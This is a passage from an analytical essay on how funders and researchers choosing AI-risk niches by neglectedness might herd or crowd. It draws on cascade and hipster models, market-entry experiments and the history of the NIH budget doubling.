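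Even a suspicion that the facts have changed can break a cascade. If everyone knows, after 100 people have chosen, that there is a 5% chance that the better option has become the worse one, the next person goes back to using private evidence and a new cascade forms. According to the survey, the new cascade has a little over a 9% chance of reversing the old one, so behaviour changes nearly twice as often as the facts do. People who work on AI risk often have reason to suspect that the facts have changed, because each new generation of AI systems may alter which problems matter. A sudden move from one niche to another is therefore weak evidence that the second has become better.

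### Being wrong in company

In a cascade, people copy a choice because they think it is probably best, but someone whose job depends on looking competent may copy a choice they think is worse. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers concerned about their reputations can have good reason to copy other managers' investments and ignore what they themselves know, although this is inefficient for society.

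Suppose that half of all grantmakers are skilled. The skilled ones all see the same evidence and reach the same view, which is right 75% of the time, while the unskilled ones' views are no better than chance. A foundation's board watches two grantmakers choose between niches A and B, assumes that each is following their own judgement, and later finds out which niche was better. The board starts with a 50% estimate that the second grantmaker is skilled, then revises it as follows.

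| Second grantmaker's choice | If it proves right | If it proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the first | 64% | 50% |
| Different from the first | 50% | 17% |

In this example, two skilled grantmakers never disagree, so if the second one disagrees and is wrong, the board concludes that she is probably the unskilled one. If both are wrong, the board thinks the signs may have misled two competent people. Even if the second grantmaker is certain the first is wrong, she gains nothing by disagreeing, and if she has any doubt, she does better to copy.

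A board that understood this would learn nothing from her agreement and would leave its estimate at 50%. She would still be much better off than if she were wrong alone.

The example assumes that skilled people make the same mistakes. Scharfstein and Stein believed that herding for the sake of reputation required a similar assumption, that better managers have more closely correlated evidence. In a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2015) showed that the original model doesn't need this assumption, except in degenerate cases. Grantmakers may therefore copy one another even if the best of them don't share the same sources.

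This motive should be weaker for donors who spend their own money than for foundation staff, who have to explain their grants to someone. It also makes bad choices harder to correct. News that would end a cascade might persuade every grantmaker in a niche that the niche is a poor one, but each might still wait for another to leave first.

A grantmaker who applies the neglectedness rule but worries about reputation will avoid a truly empty niche, however good it looks, because no other funders would share the blame if it failed. The safest choice is a niche that well-known people have called neglected and that a few respectable funders have already entered. If it fails, the grantmaker can point out that others followed the same advice. Such a niche could keep attracting grants for some time after it had stopped being neglected.

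### How a visible crowd breaks a cascade

Crowding should discourage this copying. In *Congested Observational Learning*, Eyster, Galeotti and colleagues (2014) added a penalty for crowding to the cascade model. In one version, choosing the better option is worth 1, but each earlier person who chose the same option reduces its value by k. If k is 0.1, someone would go to a restaurant they knew was worse to have ten fewer people ahead of them in the queue.

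Suppose that k is 0.1, that private evidence is right two thirds of the time, and that the first two people choose B. Everyone now gives B an 80% chance of being better. If the third person's evidence favours A, she lowers that chance to two thirds, so B's expected advantage is 2/3 − 1/3, or about 0.33. The two people ahead of her reduce her payoff from B by only 0.2, so she chooses B whatever her evidence. The fourth person does too, because the reduction is 0.3, still less than 0.33. For the fifth it is 0.4, so he chooses B only if his evidence supports it, and people after him can again learn from the choice.

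Crowding therefore breaks the cascade and makes people's choices informative. Without crowding costs, the shared belief that B is better could never rise above 80% or fall below 20%. With k at 0.1, it eventually settles above 96% or below 4%, and with k at 0.01, above 99.6% or below 0.4%. But people learn more slowly when crowding matters less. With k at 0.01 and everything else as before, 32 people in a row would copy before anyone's own evidence affected their choice again.

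Crowding costs don't always have this effect. If they depend on B's *share* of all entrants, they can't exceed a certain limit, and a herd can last forever if people don't mind them much. People can also end up alternating between A and B purely to avoid the queue, so nobody learns anything. In an AI risk niche, the value of the next dollar, S/x, keeps falling towards zero as money arrives. Funders who can see the current total should therefore stop eventually, though possibly well after the niche has become crowded.

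Eyster and colleagues assume that each person sees every earlier choice. Suppose instead that, after the first two people choose B, 50 people choose each year, knowing only the totals at the end of the previous year and ignoring the others choosing that year. With k at 0.1, the first year's 50 see a queue of two at B and all join it. The next year's 50 see a queue of 52, which reduces B's value by 5.2. That is more than B could possibly be worth to them, so they all choose A. B now has 52 people and A has 50, so the difference is two again, and the following year's 50 all choose B. The cycle can go on indefinitely, and nobody after the first two people ever uses their own evidence. The swings are caused by the same crowding penalty that broke the cascade when everyone could see the queue.

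### The hipster effect

People may move together like this even if they don't care which option is better and only want to avoid the majority. *The Hipster Effect* (Touboul, 2014) models a large population in which everyone holds one of two positions, such as two styles of dress. Some people, called mainstream, tend to follow the majority, while the rest, called hipsters, tend to oppose it. People switch at random moments, more often when they hold the position they dislike, and they learn of others' choices after a delay.

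Let z be the lead of one position over the other, from −1 to 1. In a very large population where everyone has the same delay, z changes at the rate

dz/dt = −2 [ z(t) + (2q − 1) · tanh(b · z(t − τ)) ],

where q is the share of hipsters, b is how sharply people react to a lead, and τ is the delay. The first term in the brackets is the effect of random switching, which always pulls the population towards an even split. If hipsters are the majority, the second term pushes against the lead *as it was* at time t − τ.

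With no delay, both terms reduce any lead and the split stays even. With a long delay, hipsters "create the trends they will soon try to escape," as Touboul puts it. They keep leaving a position after it has stopped being popular, build up a majority on the other side, find out about it late, and all switch back.

The calculation also gives the delay at which this starts. Write λ = (2q − 1)b for the overall strength of the reaction against the majority. If λ is 1 or less, no delay can synchronize the hipsters. Above 1, they begin to move together when the delay exceeds

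[π − arctan √(λ² − 1)] / (2 √(λ² − 1)).

One unit of time is the average period between one person's switches when the two sides are level. The thresholds below are for researchers who would normally change niche every three years.

| Strength of reaction, λ | Critical delay | In years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.93 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.5 |

So the more strongly people react to neglectedness, the more recent their information has to be. A delay of two years is plausible. Someone could compile a list of neglected niches this year from last year's grants, and a student could use it next year to choose a research topic.

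Of the models here, this one comes closest to "neglected" becoming a fashion. Entrants all try to go where others are not, but they arrive together, without copying one another, because they are reacting to the same outdated information. An entrant who said she chose the niche because it was empty would be telling the truth, so entrants' own accounts may not reveal this kind of crowding. It should leave a different trace in the records, a tendency for entry to overshoot and then reverse.

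Several conditions have to hold, however. One is that hipsters make up more than half the population, because otherwise delay doesn't upset the balance. More than half of donors in effective altruism may well support the neglectedness rule, but probably not more than half of machine-learning researchers in general.

A small group may set the direction for a larger one that follows it. Touboul found that hipsters can synchronize even without a delay if they strongly oppose the mainstream and the mainstream wants to follow the majority, even one that hipsters lead. In *Hipsters on Networks* (2017), conformists adopt whichever of two products most of their neighbours had at the previous step, and hipsters adopt the one that was less popular some time earlier. A small group can then lead to what the subtitle calls an "anti-establishment majority." In AI risk, a few funders who look for empty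 niches might similarly set a direction for many researchers who follow the funding.

Delays must also be fairly similar for people to synchronize. When Touboul made the delay longer for people who were further apart, a population of only hipsters synchronized at intermediate distances but not at very short or very long ones. The average delay was too small at short distances, and at long distances news arrived at such different times that people no longer reacted together. Word of mouth spreads news unevenly like this, whereas an annual report that everyone reads in the same week reaches them with nearly the same delay.

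Touboul's hipsters also never learn. They react to old information as though it were current, like the people in the El Farol model who all expect last week's attendance to repeat. A funder who knows that a list is two years old can allow for what has probably happened since. The model doesn't measure harm, because neither position is better than the other and anyone can leave either one without penalty.

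### Credit and the choice of problem

Researchers want credit as well as results, and competition for credit can keep them from all doing the same thing. Bergstrom and colleagues trace work on this subject to the philosopher Charles Peirce in 1897. Philip Kitcher's 1990 article *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the best-known modern statement of the idea, argued that a scientific community can do better when its members have less than pure motives.

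Suppose nine researchers can each try one of two methods. Method A has a 60% chance of working and method B a 30% chance, and adding researchers to a method doesn't improve its chance. If each researcher picks the method more likely to work, all nine choose A and the community succeeds 60% of the time. Now suppose they care only about credit, and whoever first gets a method to work receives all the credit for it. With six people on A and three on B, each has a 10% chance of credit and nobody gains by switching. If the two methods' chances are independent, at least one now works 72% of the time.

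The philosopher Michael Strevens later defended the rule that gives all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first, arguing that society gains little from a second discovery of the same thing.

Such a rule can produce the best spread of researchers in one simple case. If n equally able researchers compete for a prize P, each expects P/n. Under the logarithmic curve, the value of the next researcher is S/n. Researchers who pursue credit will therefore divide among niches in the best proportions if each niche's prize is proportional to its S. If one niche has three times the prestige it should have, it will attract three times as many researchers as it should, relative to the others.

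The same competition can bunch people on easy problems. Suppose that two researchers are choosing between two problems, each worth 1 unit of value. Either researcher is sure to solve the easy one and has a 40% chance of solving the hard one. If both work on the easy problem, each expects half the credit, which is more than the 0.4 expected from working on the hard one alone. Both therefore choose the easy problem, where the second researcher adds nothing, and together they produce 1 unit instead of the 1.4 they could expect by splitting up. If the scientific community gave the hard problem 50% more credit than it deserved, one of them would switch. Kleinberg and Oren found that excess credit for certain questions can raise total output in this way.

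Credit for partial results can have a similar effect within a niche. In an example from Bergstrom and colleagues, Daniela and Elton study how a bacterium spread from songbirds to ducks and geese. The first stage is to sequence its genome, which earns a prize of 60, and the second is to work out the biochemistry, which earns 30. Daniela has 10 units of skill and resources and Elton has 6. When they can publish each stage separately, both compete to do the sequencing, but Elton then drops out because the second stage isn't worth the set-up cost to him. Daniela takes 1.5 units of time on average to finish it alone, whereas the two of them would have taken about 0.94.

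If they could publish only the complete solution, both would stay to the end. Bergstrom and colleagues calculate that the benefit to society would be 55.28, compared with 51.03 when each stage earns separate credit. The figures come from one invented case, but the pattern is plausible for AI risk. A niche might have many people writing first papers on a new method but very few doing the slower work needed before a company could rely on it. Counting papers would make that niche look crowded even though its most useful work was largely neglected.

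Bergstrom and colleagues expect only the strongest researchers to enter a race for credit, but this assumes that everyone knows how strong everyone else is. Students choosing a specialty usually don't know who else is about to choose it or how good they are. If many beginners enter a niche that already has strong teams, they may be misjudging the competition or want something other than credit, such as training or a job.

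All these results assume that the prize doesn't depend on how many people compete for it, and Bergstrom and colleagues leave open what happens if it does. In a field where citations bring credit, each new entrant competes with the others but may also cite earlier work. If the total credit available in a niche grew in proportion to the number of people there, each person's expected credit would stay the same however many entered, and competition for credit wouldn't slow entry.

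## Laboratory experiments on entry and imitation

In theory, ten funders with the same figures can all enter the smallest niche, and many sensible people choosing in turn can all copy the first two. Since the 1980s, psychologists and economists have tested how often each happens by giving volunteers similar choices with small sums of money at stake.

### Entry games with a known capacity

In a market entry game, players decide simultaneously, without communicating, whether to enter a market or stay out. Staying out earns a fixed payment, while entering earns more than that if few players enter and less if many do. The two payments are equal when the number of entrants matches the market's capacity, which the experimenter announces beforehand. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman ran an early version and found that the number of entrants came very close to capacity. He wrote in 1988 that "to a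 psychologist, it looks like magic".

Amnon Rapoport and his colleagues spent much of the 1990s testing how widely this result held. *Market Entry Decisions In An Experimental Game Setting* (Seale and Olson, 2001) describes Rapoport's first experiment, in which players faced each of ten capacities twice. By the final session, the correlation between capacity and the number of entrants averaged 0.91, and entry fell short of capacity by an average of 1.2 people. Players in one session were not told the results until the end, but their entry still rose and fell with capacity.

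Sundali, Rapoport and Seale (1995) found in *Coordination in Market Entry Games with Symmetric Players* that groups of 20 also coordinated quickly. Choosing between niches is more like the game in *An experimental study of coordination and learning in iterated two-market entry games* (Rapoport, Seale and Winter, 2000), where players could enter either of two markets or neither. The total numbers of entrants again came close to equilibrium.

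Seale and Olson ran 100 rounds with 20 players in each group. Staying out paid 1 and entering paid 1 + 2(c − m), where c is the capacity and m the number of entrants. Each of ten capacities came up once in every ten rounds, in random order. Three groups played under these basic rules. Their results for four of the capacities follow.

| Capacity | Average entrants over ten rounds, by group | Entrants the first time, by group |
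|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9, 5.8, 4.7 | 9, 12, 8 |
| 9 | 8.5, 8.8, 8.7 | 5, 3, 3 |
| 13 | 11.9, 11.9, 12.5 | 8, 14, 12 |
| 17 | 16.6, 16.2, 16.6 | 16, 15, 17 |

The average number of entrants is very close to capacity, but the number on the first attempt is often far from it. When 12 people entered the market with room for five, each got −13 instead of the 1 they would have got by staying out. Still, people did not generally enter too often on their first attempts. They overfilled some markets and left others half empty, but over all ten capacities, which add up to 100 places, the three groups made 98, 96 and 99 entries.

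Rapoport found that players followed fixed rules of their own, which differed a good deal from person to person, rather than choosing at random with the odds that one equilibrium of the game requires. Practice didn't reduce the differences, according to *Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games*, a 1998 paper by Rapoport and three colleagues. As in Arthur's bar, this variety probably kept the players from all entering at once.

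Entry also tracked capacity closely when players did not know the capacity exactly. In one of Seale and Olson's groups, players knew only that it would be one of five consecutive numbers, such as 5 to 9, and the correlation between capacity and entry was 0.91, compared with about 0.95 under the basic rules.

This is the best evidence against assuming that people crowd whenever they choose independently, but in some entry games with an entry fee and stiffer competition for a fixed number of places, players never converged on equilibrium.

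### Why a full market can still be crowded

Capacity in these games is the number of entrants at which entering earns no more than staying out, which is about twice the number that would be best for the group. With a capacity of 10, ten entrants get 1 each, the same as they would get by staying out. Five entrants would get 11 each, and the group would be 50 better off. Sundali and colleagues calculated how much their players could have earned by entering less and taking turns, but neither their players nor Seale and Olson's showed any sign of doing so. In the strict sense, these markets were crowded even when players coordinated remarkably well.

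In *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, Duffy and Hopkins (2004) had nine groups of six players play 100 rounds of a market entry game. In each round, a player could stay out for $8 or enter a market that paid each entrant $8.20 if two entered and $6.20 if three did. Players in every group earned less than $8 a round on average, so all nine groups would have earned more if nobody had ever entered.

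Researchers who compete for posts or credit are in much the same position as these players, but funders who want the most total good should stop sooner.

Total entry can match capacity even when the wrong people enter. Seale and Olson charged each player in two groups between 1 and 5 points to enter. In equilibrium, the players charged least would enter most often, 680 times, and those charged most would never enter. Total entry followed capacity as closely as before, but the players charged least entered only 370 times and those charged most entered 204 times. Similarly, a niche could have the right number of researchers while better-suited people worked elsewhere.

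Coordination failed in small markets that needed a minimum number of entrants. In one group, entrants paid a penalty unless at least ten people entered. With a capacity of 12, ten entrants would have earned 5 each instead of 1. Four people entered the first time that capacity came up, and nobody entered in the other nine rounds with that capacity. Markets with room for 14 or more always drew at least ten entrants. In a second group, with a threshold of five, capacities of 5, 6 and 7 never attracted enough people, while larger ones nearly always did. Only one group played each version, but the result fits the earlier example of a niche with a funding threshold. The experiments give more reason to expect too few entrants than too many in such niches.

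Duffy and Hopkins also varied what players could see. Some learned only their own payoffs and didn't know they were playing with other people. After each round, others saw how many players had entered, and the rest saw what each player had chosen. Knowing the total made little difference. Two of the three groups that saw individual choices settled into having the same two players always enter, one group from round 54 and the other from round 85. Standard theories of learning predict no benefit from seeing individual choices. It may have helped because players could tell from the choices, but not from the total, that two particular people were committed to entering.

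### Entry when payoffs depend on skill

All entrants in Rapoport's games earned the same, apart from any fee, so nobody had a reason to think they would do better than the rest. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo changed this by ranking the entrants. If a market had a capacity of c, the top c entrants shared $50, with higher ranks getting more, and every other entrant lost $10. Entrants as a group therefore broke even when their number exceeded the capacity by five, and lost money when it exceeded the capacity by more.

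The ranking was determined by chance in some rounds and by a test of skill, such as puzzles or trivia, in others. Players took the test only after making all their entry decisions. Camerer and Lovallo recruited some volunteers through an ordinary advertisement and others who knew before signing up that skill at trivia would affect their earnings.

More people entered when rank depended on skill than when it depended on chance. The difference was larger among players who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter, and entrants in that group lost money on average in the skill rounds. Players also forecast how many others would enter, and their forecasts were about right. They expected the average entrant to lose money but thought they would do better themselves.

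Camerer and Lovallo called the mistake "reference group neglect". People who had volunteered because they were good at trivia compared themselves with the general public, although their rivals had volunteered for the same reason.

Suppose a research programme has 20 places and the top 100 of 500 students apply. Each applicant knows that she is in the top fifth of students. If she forgets that the other applicants are too, she will expect to be in the top fifth of applicants and get a place. All 100 can make this mistake even if they judge their own ability accurately, and 80 of them will be rejected.

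Career choices in AI risk resemble this experiment more than Rapoport's. Places go to the applicants who rank highest, and people apply for technical research because they think they are good at it. They usually commit before they find out where they rank. Grantmaking resembles the experiment less, because a grant is no less effective when another funder has better judgement. But a grantmaker who believes she can pick the few good projects left in a full niche may be making the same mistake, if everyone still funding that niche believes it too.

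Experimenters have also found too many entrants in winner-take-all contests, which are a little like races for scientific credit. The excess grew with the number of people who could enter.

Overconfidence doesn't always cause crowding. Collins's behavioural economics chapter *Overconfidence* describes a 2007 experiment by Don Moore and colleagues in which people again gave too much weight to their own abilities and too little to their competitors'. Too many entered when the industry looked easy, but too few when it looked hard. People seem to forget that a hard task is hard for everyone else. If this carries over to AI risk, applicants are likely to overfill niches where a newcomer can get a first result in a few weeks and avoid ones that seem to demand unusual mathematics or years of government experience, even when both have the same number of places per qualified person.

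### Perspective neglect

Camerer and Lovallo's players thought about their rivals but misjudged their own chances against them. People can also fail to think about rivals at all. In 2010 Uri Simonsohn studied when eBay sellers schedule their auctions to end. Sellers favour the hours when most buyers are online, but so many do this that the extra auctions outnumber the extra buyers. Auctions that end at popular times are more likely to get no bids, and the winning bids are lower. These sellers had money at stake and could have checked how many other auctions were ending.

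In *Perspective neglect*, Williams, Lieberman and Amir (2021) argue that people often know what others are likely to do but don't use that knowledge unless something prompts them. In one experiment, 422 adults imagined choosing one of four times to visit a bank on a busy day when they had no time to queue. A separate group had rated 2:30 p.m. as the quietest time. About 31% chose it without a prompt, compared with 56% of those who were first reminded to consider when other people would go and why.

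A second version, with 304 people, included a reminder to think about when the bank would be congested, without mentioning other people's reasons. This raised the share choosing 2:30 from 36% to 42%, while a reminder about what other customers might be thinking raised it to 55%. The difference between the two reminders could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Still, the result suggests that advice to avoid crowded areas is less effective than advice to ask who else has the same reasons for going there.

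The paper's one experiment with real stakes is less convincing. It invited 100 business students to pick one of 36 times to play a video game for $5, with a lottery wherever several picked the same time. Students who had read a reminder would have had a 45% chance of winning against students who hadn't, compared with a 36% chance for the unreminded students. The paper reports this difference as highly significant, but each figure has a standard error of five percentage points, so a nine-point gap could easily arise by chance. A clearer sign of an effect is that 14% of reminded students chose a 1:15 slot instead of the popular 1:00, compared with 2% of the others.

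People don't need to be reminded of other people's plans when those plans are obvious. In another experiment, participants planned a long weekend that included a trip to the beach. When the Friday was July 4, an American public holiday, only about 7% chose it for the beach, with or without a reminder. When it was July 11, an ordinary working day that they had off, a reminder raised the share from 20% to 35%. A funder might similarly expect a rush after a famous result that everyone in the field has read, but not after a ranking she considers her own discovery.

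The reminders worked by sending people where others weren't, which helps only if most people don't get one. If the participants in the first bank experiment had been the bank's only customers, the reminder would have increased crowding. Without it, about half went at 9:00, and each person would have shared a time with about 37% of the others. With it, more than half went at 2:30, and the figure would have been 43%. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend the reminder for individuals rather than whole groups. They suggest that an organization wanting to help everyone might vary the reminders from person to person, as a navigation app might send drivers along different routes. A public list of neglected niches has the same weakness as a reminder that all customers read.

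### Copying in a laboratory

*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) tested the other way people might converge, by copying. The experimenter secretly picked one of two urns at random. Two thirds of the balls in one urn were marked *a*, and two thirds of those in the other were marked *b*. Six participants took turns to draw a ball in private, put it back and announce which urn they thought it had come from. Each earned $2 for a correct guess. A cascade should start once one urn is two guesses ahead.

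In the basic version, cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which early guesses favored one urn strongly enough to start one. When each ball points to the right urn two thirds of the time, about one cascade in five should settle on the wrong urn. Angela Hung and Charles Plott replicated the result in 2001 and also varied how participants were paid. Participants were more willing to announce what their own ball suggested when everyone was paid if the majority was right, and they copied more when they were paid for agreeing with the majority. Funders who care only about the group's success may therefore share more of their evidence than funders who, like the grantmakers in Scharfstein and Stein's model, fear standing out.

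Later work suggests that people copy less than the theory predicts. Georg Weizsäcker's 2010 meta-analysis pooled 13 experiments of this kind. When people would have earned more by following others against their own evidence, they did so less than half the time. On average, they followed only when the odds that their own evidence was misleading exceeded two to one, though anything better than even should have been enough. This reluctance to copy helps those who choose later, as slight overconfidence does in the cascade models. In experiments with longer queues, cascades often collapsed and formed again, and those that switched urns moved more often from the wrong urn to the right one.

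Experience may help too. *Information Cascades*, by Jonathan Alevy, Michael Haigh and John List, reports an experiment in which traders from the Chicago Board of Trade judged the quality of earlier people's evidence better than students did. Experienced grantmakers may have a similar advantage over people choosing a first job, although traders find out whether they were right far more often than grantmakers do.

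Participants in an experiment can make identical choices without copying each other, as when three people guess the same urn because all three drew the same letter. Boğaçhan Çelen and Shachar Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, therefore had participants reveal their beliefs as well as their choices, to identify who would have made the same choice whatever private evidence they saw. Grant databases record only choices, so if ten grants go to one niche, the databases can't show whether the later funders ignored their own evidence.

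### How far the results carry over

People who choose a research niche get much less practice than the players in these games. Seale and Olson's players made 100 choices in about two hours, while someone who changes niche every three years would need 300 years to make as many. The closest laboratory equivalent to a new niche is therefore the first time players face a given market capacity. The first time the market had room for five, groups sent in 8, 9 and 12 people.

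A niche also has no announced capacity. In experiments with an uncertain capacity, people coped with a range such as 5 to 9, but estimates of how much money a new research area could use might differ by a factor of ten. Players' mistakes in an entry game partly cancel out, which is less likely when everyone relies on the same published ranking.

None of these experiments tested the effect of labeling a market neglected. The entry games used no such label, and the cascade experiments had no penalty for crowding. A direct test could give some players a list of the markets that had been emptiest several rounds earlier, and compare their entry decisions with those of players who saw current totals or no list. If the hipster model is right, too many players with the old list should enter the listed markets and then leave together.

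Nearly all these experiments forbade communication, so in that respect avoiding crowding was harder than it is in real life. A foundation can ask other foundations what they plan to fund before it commits money, and a student can ask a supervisor how many people applied last year. Asking would help someone who hadn't thought about the other applicants, but probably not someone like Camerer and Lovallo's players, who correctly forecast how many others would enter and entered anyway.

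## What surges of money and attention did in other sciences

Players in an entry game can leave a crowded market in the next round, whereas a scientist who joins a crowded field may have spent ten years training for it. Economists have used records of pay, grants and publications to study what happens when a lot of money enters a scientific field and how willing scientists are to switch topics. Few of these studies have a control group as clean as a laboratory experiment's, so it is often hard to tell what would have happened without the money.

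### Money that goes into salaries

Most research money pays for people, and training more of them takes years. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, compared American government research spending with survey data on the pay of scientists and engineers. Pay rose significantly with spending, particularly for physicists and aeronautical engineers, who often work on defence. According to the commentary *rerouting the pork barrel*, mining and civil engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, didn't get these raises, which makes a general rise in pay a less likely explanation.

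If a research budget grows by 10% and salaries grow by 4%, the budget buys only about 6% more work. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research spending achieves may be 30 to 50% too high because they leave out wage increases. A programme that seemed to pay for ten extra projects would have paid for seven or eight. Companies without government money also have to match the higher salaries, so they can afford less research.

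Higher pay should attract more people in the long run, so this problem is worst when money arrives quickly. Its severity also depends on which people are scarce. A new AI risk niche might easily attract more beginners but have only a few people able to lead a team, and funders who compete for those few may mostly raise their pay.

### The doubling of the NIH budget

Between 1998 and 2003, the US Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, from $13.6 billion to $27.1 billion. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015) says that the size and speed of the increase surprised researchers, which makes it a useful natural experiment. After 2003, the budget stayed roughly flat and inflation reduced its value.

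The best-known analysis, Freeman and Van Reenen's *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009), includes a table of figures on the NIH's standard grants to individual investigators. The table combines first-time applicants with those the NIH had funded before.

| Year | Applications | Awards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 20,483 | 6,266 | 31% |
| 2003 | 24,702 | 7,450 | 30% |
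| 2006 | 29,221 | 6,061 | 21% |

While the budget was growing, applications and awards increased at about the same rate, much as the number of entrants tracked capacity in the laboratory experiments. Over the next three years, the NIH made 19% fewer awards but received 18% more applications. The fall in awards alone would have lowered the success rate to about 25%, so the extra applications accounted for a little under half of the drop.

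Some of those applications came from people reapplying. Of the first-time applicants who won a grant in 2003, 49% did so with their original proposal, compared with 34% in 2006. According to *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return*, the number of people applying for research project grants also grew, from about 60,000 in the five years ending in 2003 to almost 90,000 in the five years ending in 2015, while the number who received one stayed at about 27,500.

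The new money paid for many more postdocs, researchers with doctorates in temporary posts. Freeman and Van Reenen found that their number rose quickly while the number of principal investigators, who run the laboratories, barely changed. Many of the new postdocs came from abroad, so the supply of junior researchers was much less fixed than the supply of physicists in Goolsbee's study. The shortage was in permanent posts. About three quarters of postdocs in the 1970s went on to academic jobs, but no more than 20 to 30% of those in the 2000s could expect an academic research position.

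Output didn't clearly rise to match. American biomedical publications grew at a steady rate after 1999, and the share of American science articles in biology and medicine didn't increase. Freeman and Van Reenen also cite a study that compared scientists who had just won an NIH grant with those who had just missed one. Winning made only a small difference to how much they published, though the difference was larger for younger scientists.

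Hur and colleagues used surveys of 3,669 biomedical postdocs from 1995, 2001 and 2003 to study the doubling of the NIH budget. After the budget rose, postdocs stayed longer in their posts. The number of papers they published did not change significantly overall, though foreign postdocs with permanent residence did publish more. The surveys ended in the last year of the doubling, so they don't cover what the postdocs achieved later.

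None of this proves that the money was wasted, since paper counts don't measure whether the research got better. Freeman and Van Reenen say they can't rule out that it did. Twenty years later, Sampat (2023), in *Doubling Down*, judged the effects "mixed, at best", and described pressure to give out each year's money.

### Speed and sudden stops

Freeman and Van Reenen blamed much of the trouble on the speed of the increase, and explained why with a model that economists use for business investment. The number of researchers in a field, K, changes from year to year according to

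K(t) = I(t) + (1 − δ) · K(t − 1),

where I is the number of new researchers and δ is the share who leave each year.

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and 5% leave each year, so it needs 50 new ones a year to stay the same size. If its funders want to double it to 2,000 in five years, they have to bring in about 271 people a year. Once the field reaches 2,000, it needs only 100 a year, so nearly two thirds of the places for newcomers disappear even though nobody has cut the budget. If the funders take twenty years instead, they need about 128 people a year, and the later drop to 100 is much smaller.

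Fast growth also disrupts research. Freeman and Van Reenen assume that setting up five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as setting up one. If disruption rises with the square of the number set up in a year, setting up five in one year causes 25 units of disruption, while setting up one a year for five years causes a total of five.

The NIH budget had already been growing fast, though. *The writing on the wall* gives an average of about 9% a year from 1970 to 1998, compared with close to 15% during the doubling. At 9% a year, the budget would have reached $27.1 billion in 2006 anyway, so the doubling brought the money forward by about three years. The bigger change came when growth then stopped. Universities had hired people and built laboratories on the assumption that it would continue.

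*Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators* also blames the recession that began in 2008 and the automatic federal spending cuts of 2013 for making things worse. *Strategies from UW-Madison for rescuing biomedical research in the US* puts the success rate at about 15% by 2015, half the rate in 2000. It attributes the drop partly to more investigators and partly to the NIH moving money from grants to contracts and its own laboratories. The number of postdocs had also been rising rapidly since the early 1980s.

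The NIH record is therefore stronger evidence against suddenly stopping growth than against fast growth alone. Success rates held up while the money grew. The excess of applicants appeared afterwards and lasted more than a decade, partly because people who had trained for this work had few other uses for their skills. But applications for one award for young doctors who want to do research fell by a third once the budget stopped growing, according to *NIH research funding and early career physician scientists*.

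Freeman and Van Reenen recommend steady growth, with reserve funds to support laboratories when funding falls. That seems right for biomedical research, but slower growth is a drawback when a problem is urgent. In the example above, the field has about 1,350 researchers after five years under the slower plan, instead of 2,000. Someone who expects very capable AI by then may reasonably prefer the other 650 and accept that many of them will later struggle to find jobs.

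### Diminishing returns to a person or to a field

A field can also waste money by giving too much of it to the same people. Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016), in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, matched the grants of 12,720 researchers in Québec from 1998 to 2012 with their publications. About a fifth to a quarter of the researchers, depending on the discipline, received 80% of the money.

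Mongeon and colleagues assumed that a researcher's output is proportional to their funding to the power β. If β is 1, doubling the funding doubles the output, and a smaller β means diminishing returns. Their estimates for the number of articles were as follows.

| Discipline | β, all researchers | β, without outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Natural sciences and engineering | 0.32 | 0.92 |
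| Social sciences | 0.19 | 0.64 |

With β at 0.25, a health researcher with twice as much money publishes only about 19% more articles. But the estimates depend heavily on a few researchers. In natural sciences and engineering, removing 60 of the 3,142 researchers raised β from 0.32 to 0.92, which is close to constant returns. For highly cited articles in the same discipline, β was 1.22 without outliers, so returns were increasing.

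The comparison is between people who differ in much more than their funding. A clinical trial, for example, costs more than a theoretical paper but is not necessarily a poorer use of money. Mongeon and colleagues also cite a study of 720 American bioscientists in which a laboratory with a 10% larger budget published 7.5% more articles, so returns diminished there too, but less steeply.

These results are weak evidence about whether a *field* has too much money. If returns diminish for each researcher, a funder can do better by supporting more researchers in the same field. So if a niche's leading organization no longer uses extra money well, a funder should check whether anyone else in the niche could before concluding that the niche is full.

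### What it takes to move a scientist

Funders who have tried to draw scientists into neglected topics have often attracted too few of them, whereas the earlier cases involved too much money or too many people.

Most NIH grants go to projects that scientists propose themselves, but the NIH also sets aside money for research on topics it chooses. In the online appendix to Myers's *The Elasticity of Science*, NIH staff said they used these targeted calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where they had no active grants. One NIH director said the calls were partly meant to open up relatively neglected fields. Each call therefore resembles a published claim that a niche is neglected, but it also comes with $2–3 million in funding.

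Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used records of who applied for funding to estimate how much money it takes to change what scientists study. He measured how similar each scientist's earlier papers were to the topic of each funding call, and found that this similarity affected the decision to apply far more than money did. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

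Myers estimates that scientists would need about four times as much expected funding to accept a project one standard deviation less similar to their past work. That is a small change. In one of his examples, a virologist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, and one standard deviation is roughly the difference between testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys next and testing a vaccine against the monkey equivalent of HIV.

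Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, estimates that getting a scientist to change direction by 30% takes about $4 million in expected funding, much more than any common NIH grant. Myers also compared winning and losing applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances differed because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more than the losers, and more of what they published was close to the topic of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years.

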